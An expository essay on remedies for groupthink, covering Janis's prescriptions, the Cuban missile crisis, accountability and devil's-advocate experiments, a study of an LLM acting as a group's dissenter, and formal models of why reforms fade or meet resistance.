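A remedy can fail, lose its effect over time, or meet resistance. Suppose that after the trouble with the catamarans, Ruth makes Tom the critic of every large purchase at the ferry company. The remedy fails if Tom does the job well and the managers still choose as badly as before. Its effect fades if they choose better for a year and then stop listening to him. It meets resistance if Ruth abolishes the role because Tom talked the managers out of a boat she wanted. To show failure, a researcher needs to compare groups that have a critic with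 similar groups that don't. To show fading, she has to measure the same groups repeatedly over months or years. To show resistance, she needs evidence of who weakened the reform and why.

### What Janis prescribed

The table lists all nine remedies and the step in Janis's causal model that each should prevent. Janis explicitly said that setting up outside groups prevents insulation. The other matches are inferences from what each remedy does.

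| Remedy | Link it should break |
|---|---|
| The leader asks every member to be a critic, and accepts criticism of his own judgement | Concurrence-seeking leads to self-censorship and pressure on dissenters |
| Senior people assign a task without saying what answer they expect | Partial leadership leads to concurrence-seeking |
| Several groups under different leaders work on the same question | Insulation leads to concurrence-seeking |
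| Members discuss the plan with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report back | Insulation leads to a poor search for information |
| Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members | Insulation and similar backgrounds lead to concurrence-seeking |
| At least one member plays devil's advocate at every meeting that weighs alternatives | Self-censorship leads to an illusion of unanimity |
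| The group spends a long session on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions | Stereotypes and a sense of invulnerability lead members to ignore warnings |
| The group splits into subgroups under different chairs, then argues out the differences | Concurrence-seeking leads to a survey of few alternatives |
| After a preliminary agreement, a "second-chance" meeting hears every remaining doubt | An illusion of unanimity leads to a failure to re-examine the preferred option |

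None of Janis's nine remedies relieves stress, even though he thought members agree largely for comfort. A devil's advocate takes some of that comfort away. Janis warned that open criticism could cause rejection, depression and anger, and could prolong a debate when a crisis needed a quick answer. He also warned that outside groups might leak secrets, and that a leader who hated the group's consensus could end up in a power struggle with the members.

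Most of the remedies also need the leader's cooperation. Groups whose leader likes to push his own plan need them most, but that leader has the least reason to adopt them. Janis observed that executives change their procedures only to avoid repeating serious errors that have deflated their self-images, which describes Kennedy in 1961 quite well.

### The missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. For nearly two weeks Kennedy and a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, argued over what to do. Janis wrote that Kennedy's changes to how his advisers worked "ensured" that essentially the same group did not repeat the mistakes of the Bay of Pigs.

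In his 1972 book, Janis described how President Kennedy changed the way his advisers worked. Kennedy asked them to question everything as generalists instead of speaking for their departments. He invited outsiders, relaxed the usual protocol, had the advisers work in subgroups, and stayed away from some meetings so that they would talk more freely. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the President's speechwriter, had the job of attacking weak arguments.

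Janis did not know that Kennedy had secretly taped many of the meetings, and historians could study most of the recordings only from the 1990s. On the first day, 16 October, Kennedy said, "We're going to take out these missiles." This somewhat supports McCauley's view that the early agreement to respond with force was itself groupthink. But that evening McNamara told the group that he did not think the missiles were mainly a military problem, and raised the idea of a blockade. Janis's model does not predict that a senior member would openly doubt the premise on the first day. People can also agree quickly because they share an assumption, and nearly everyone in Washington assumed that the missiles had to go.

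The later meetings only partly fit Janis's account. When Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested offering the Soviet Union concessions, several colleagues attacked him. On 27 October most of ExComm opposed trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, while Kennedy kept arguing for it. He settled the matter that evening with a handful of advisers. His brother then assured the Soviet ambassador, without the rest of ExComm knowing, that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. The historian Sheldon Stern, who studied the tapes of the meetings for many years, concludes that Kennedy repeatedly resisted advisers who wanted to use force.

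If Stern is right, the peaceful ending owed much to Kennedy's own caution, and Kennedy reached part of the decision by consulting fewer advisers, the opposite of what Janis advised. The best evidence for the remedies comes from the first week. Kennedy began by favouring an air strike and ended by choosing a blockade, so several days of argument among people with different views seem to have changed his mind.

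Comparing the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis still means comparing one group with itself. By October 1962 Kennedy had been President for 21 months instead of twelve weeks and knew better whose advice to trust. He also had clear photographs, whereas in 1961 he had the CIA's guesses about an uprising. Any of these differences could have improved the discussion without a change in procedure.

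### Making members answer for the decision

Researchers have tested accountability more directly than most of Janis's nine remedies, though it was not one of them. In *Managing Group Decision Making Processes*, Kroon, Hart and Van Kreveld (1991) had 140 third-year social science students at three Dutch universities play prison administrators and make three decisions about problems that followed a riot. Some students expected to answer individually for what their group decided, others expected to answer collectively, and a control group expected neither.

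Both kinds of accountability reduced the signs of groupthink, and individual accountability reduced them more. Members who expected to answer for the decision found it harder to agree, tried more often to influence one another, and shared influence more equally. They also made less risky decisions. Esser adds that accountable groups made better decisions, but only one rater scored decision quality, so the reliability of those scores is unknown.

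A 1992 follow-up gave groups a different task, ranking six business school applicants from their CVs. Accountability again had some of the expected effects, but only among men. Accountable groups of men shared influence more evenly and were more convinced that they could do better with more information. Among women, the groups without accountability shared influence most equally. Esser lists no effect on the quality of the rankings, which the researchers could compare with experts' rankings. The benefit may depend on who is in the group, or the first result may have been partly due to chance.

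Kroon and colleagues expected accountability to help groups that avoid thinking about a likely failure, but not groups carried away by the prospect of a great success. Kennedy's advisers before the Bay of Pigs had some features of both kinds of group.

These results are also in tension with the experiment by Turner and colleagues, in which threatened groups decided better when they had an excuse for failing, which made them less answerable for a bad result. The two findings are compatible if asking people to explain how they reached a decision helps, but threatening them with embarrassment over how it turned out hurts. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reached a similar view in their 1999 review of research on accountability. They found that accountability makes people think more self-critically mainly when they must justify their reasoning, not just the outcome, to an audience whose opinion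 they don't know. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to adopt it. So asking Anna to justify her fuel estimate to Ruth after Ruth has announced her own could make matters worse.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Researchers have studied two formal ways of bringing disagreement into a decision. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both techniques better than simply taking an expert's advice. Schwenk had pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found stronger evidence for devil's advocacy.

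That is good evidence that criticism improves decisions. It is weaker evidence about groupthink, because many of these experiments involved people deciding alone, or groups that the experimenters had not tried to make close-knit or anxious. Someone who reads an expert's report and a critique of it has more information than someone who reads only the report, so they would probably decide better even if they had never felt any pressure to agree.

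In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates, who are appointed to object, with people who really disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more original thoughts, while groups with a devil's advocate tended to think up more arguments for the view they already held. Another experiment tested three versions of the role, including one in which the others knew that the advocate believed what he was arguing. Sincere dissent from someone who hadn't been assigned the role did better than all three. When a leader has asked someone to object, the others seem able to treat the objections as part of an assigned role.

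George Ball's experience as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam suggests that Janis's advice to appoint an advocate could produce the domesticated dissenter Janis complained about. Since leaders can't appoint someone to dissent sincerely, they can instead avoid punishing people who already do.

### A computer program as the dissenter

Colleagues may resent or discount a person who plays devil's advocate, so a machine might do the job with less harm to anyone. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with a large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random, who discussed by text chat whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions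 led seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The junior also believed that the seniors' opinion would affect his or her pay, although everyone received the same amount.

Every group held one 20-minute discussion without the program and one with it. In half the groups, the program posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually phrased as a question. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to the program, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel, so the seniors could not tell whose objection they were reading. The table gives the juniors' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

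| | No program | Program argues | Program also passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The program's own counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, but the secret channel, designed to protect them, made them feel less safe. The increase in typing was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Interviews suggest why juniors felt less safe. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who saw colleagues ignore his idea when the program presented it in its own words learned that they did not care for it, but could not step in to defend it. Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for the program to post, and by then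 the discussion might have moved on.

The groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80 per cent of the time, and Lee and colleagues found that the program left most final decisions unchanged. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether any group decided well. It does show that a remedy can make the dissenter happier without giving the dissent more influence. That would look like success to an outsider, though it closely resembles what happened to Ball.

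Only 12 juniors used each version of the program, and they were acting out preferences the researchers had given them. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A better model might argue more persuasively, but that would not help much with a senior who ignores a message because a machine wrote it.

### Evidence over months and years

Field studies of these remedies are rare, and long follow-ups are rarer. None of the studies in Esser's 1998 review followed a working group that adopted Janis's advice. Most of the experiments lasted an hour or two. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner went a little further in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), which compared these three methods among fast-rising middle managers over time. But the study took place in a laboratory, where the managers' decisions did not affect their careers. Janis complained in 1971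 that behavioural scientists had few chances to work on policy-making in large organisations, and this remains largely true of research on remedies.

The evidence on long-term effects comes from single cases, and the results are mixed. NASA's safety reforms after *Challenger* partly eroded, while Nokia's new board got top managers talking more openly after 2012. After failing to foresee the Arab attack of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit still existed fifty years later, when the Hamas attack of October 2023 surprised the service again. It is hard to say whether the unit worked, because nobody knows how many smaller mistakes it prevented.

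### Will reforms fade if rewards stay the same?

McEntire predicts that a reform that changes what people say they value, but not what the organisation rewards, will bring an early improvement and then a return to the old pattern, which will come faster if the unchanged incentives are stronger. For example, employees who still win promotion by pleasing their superiors will learn to do so using the reform's vocabulary.

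Most of Janis's remedies are of this kind. Ruth can ask for criticism at every meeting, but if she also decides Anna's bonus, Anna has to guess whether Ruth means it. McEntire would instead separate the person who receives a report from the person who judges its author. He also suggests outside reviews and internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on whether a project will finish on time and gain if they are right.

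Even then, he expects that an audit office that causes too much friction will have its remit narrowed, and that a "red team", a group whose job is to find flaws in a plan, will lose its budget or start treating its reviews as a formality. He argues that a review body will last only if it reports to someone who doesn't run what it reviews, has a budget that its targets can't cut, and offers its staff careers that don't depend on those targets' goodwill. He thinks it will need defending even with all three protections.

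This advice is sensible, but he acknowledges that he has not tested it. The prediction is also hard to refute, because he can say that managers resisted a red team if they abolish it and captured it if they keep it. He would need to specify in advance what a captured red team looks like, for instance one whose objections never change a plan. Managers may also close a review body for good reasons. If Tom's objections were mostly wrong and delayed every purchase by a month, Ruth might abolish his role without being in denial.

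McEntire's main evidence that the effects fade is weaker than it looks. He writes that meta-analyses consistently find that 60 to 80 per cent of organisational change efforts fail, citing a 2000 article by Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria in *Harvard Business Review*. That article is not a meta-analysis, and it offers no data for its failure rate of about 70 per cent. In 2011 Mark Hughes examined five publications that gave the 70 per cent figure, including Beer and Nohria's, and found no valid and reliable evidence for it in any of them.

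### How fast can judgement return?

A reform can also look like a failure because it works slowly. In Galindo-Silva's model, members who expect trouble for asking questions eventually stop forming their own judgements. Protecting dissenters works at once if some members still have doubts and are merely afraid to act on them. Members who have stopped forming doubts won't start to dissent just because it is safe, so the group must wait for them to reconsider their habits or for new members to replace them.

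That sets a limit on recovery. Let *J*₀ be the share of members who have kept their judgement, and *d* the share who neither reconsider nor leave in a given period. After *T* periods the share with independent judgement can't exceed

1 − (1 − *J*₀)*d*ᵀ,

even if everyone who reconsiders or joins decides to think independently. Suppose only 2 per cent of a group have kept their judgement and one member in twenty reconsiders or leaves in each period. The ceiling is then 7 per cent after one period, 12 per cent after two, 16 per cent after three and 20 per cent after four. In Galindo-Silva's worked example, a temporary programme of support must last at least three periods before the group has any chance of recovering by itself afterwards, and at least four before recovery is certain.

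If people changed their habits only by being replaced, and a body of twenty replaced one member a year, those periods would be years. A one-year trial of the same programme would show a small improvement followed by a relapse. An observer might conclude that the remedy had failed or that the group had resisted it, when the organisers had stopped too soon. The limit assumes constant turnover, so an organisation could recover faster by rotating or hiring people more quickly.

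Protecting dissent can even do harm at first. Suppose a group gains 1 when a member rightly departs from a failing routine, loses 2 when a member departs from it wrongly, and loses 0.5 when members stick to it. Departing is then worthwhile only if members are right at least half the time, and members of a group that has had little practice may be right less often. Galindo-Silva avoids concluding that a group should train its members first and protect them later, because acting on their judgement also gives members practice.

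In the model, people suspect a questioner's motives when questions are rare. This suggests a reason to prefer those of Janis's remedies that require everyone to raise doubts, because a doubt then reveals nothing about the person who raises it. Galindo-Silva makes this point about the mandatory "pre-mortem", an exercise in which members imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Janis's second-chance meeting, where every member must voice any remaining doubts, works in much the same way, as does his advice to make every member a critic. Appointing a single devil's advocate does not change the other members' silence.

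### Why a group might want dissent and then resent it

Bénabou's model can explain resistance even when no one is protecting a career. Denial comforts members after bad news but leaves them worse off on average if continuing a failing project does harm. Before any news arrives, they therefore have reason to appoint devil's advocates and set up protections for whistle-blowers, so that someone will make them face the facts.

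Their attitude changes once the bad news is real and everyone has committed. In the earlier example, a failing project is worth −3, members in denial expect it to be worth 1, and their feelings while waiting have a weight of 0.3. With hope, the wait is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to each member. If a dissenter proves that the project is failing, the wait is worth 0.3 × (−3) = −0.9 instead. Each member is 1.2 worse off, and since nobody can undo the decision, they gain nothing from knowing the truth, so they have good reason to refuse to listen. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed.

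A dissenter who speaks before the others have acted has a better chance, because the group can still avoid the loss. With the same numbers, every member would gain if they all faced the truth together, unless they gave their feelings a weight above 3.1, meaning that hope mattered to them roughly three times as much as the result. But each member gains only if most of the others change course too, and members may suspect the dissenter's motives. If the weight is between 0.35 and 3.1, members left to themselves will always end up in denial, even though they would all be better off facing the facts together. A rule adopted in advance is most useful to groups in this range.

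Bénabou's argument is theoretical, and the laws and offices he mentions could have other origins. Legislators may protect whistle-blowers to help the public, regardless of what their colleagues would have wanted. Still, his account implies that timing matters more than Janis allowed. Kennedy changed his procedures between crises, when nobody had hopes to protect. The second-chance meeting comes at nearly the last moment when bad news is still useful, but by then members have a plan they like. If Bénabou is right, then before anyone suggests another boat, Ruth should give Tom his role as critic and make it hard for herself to take it away.
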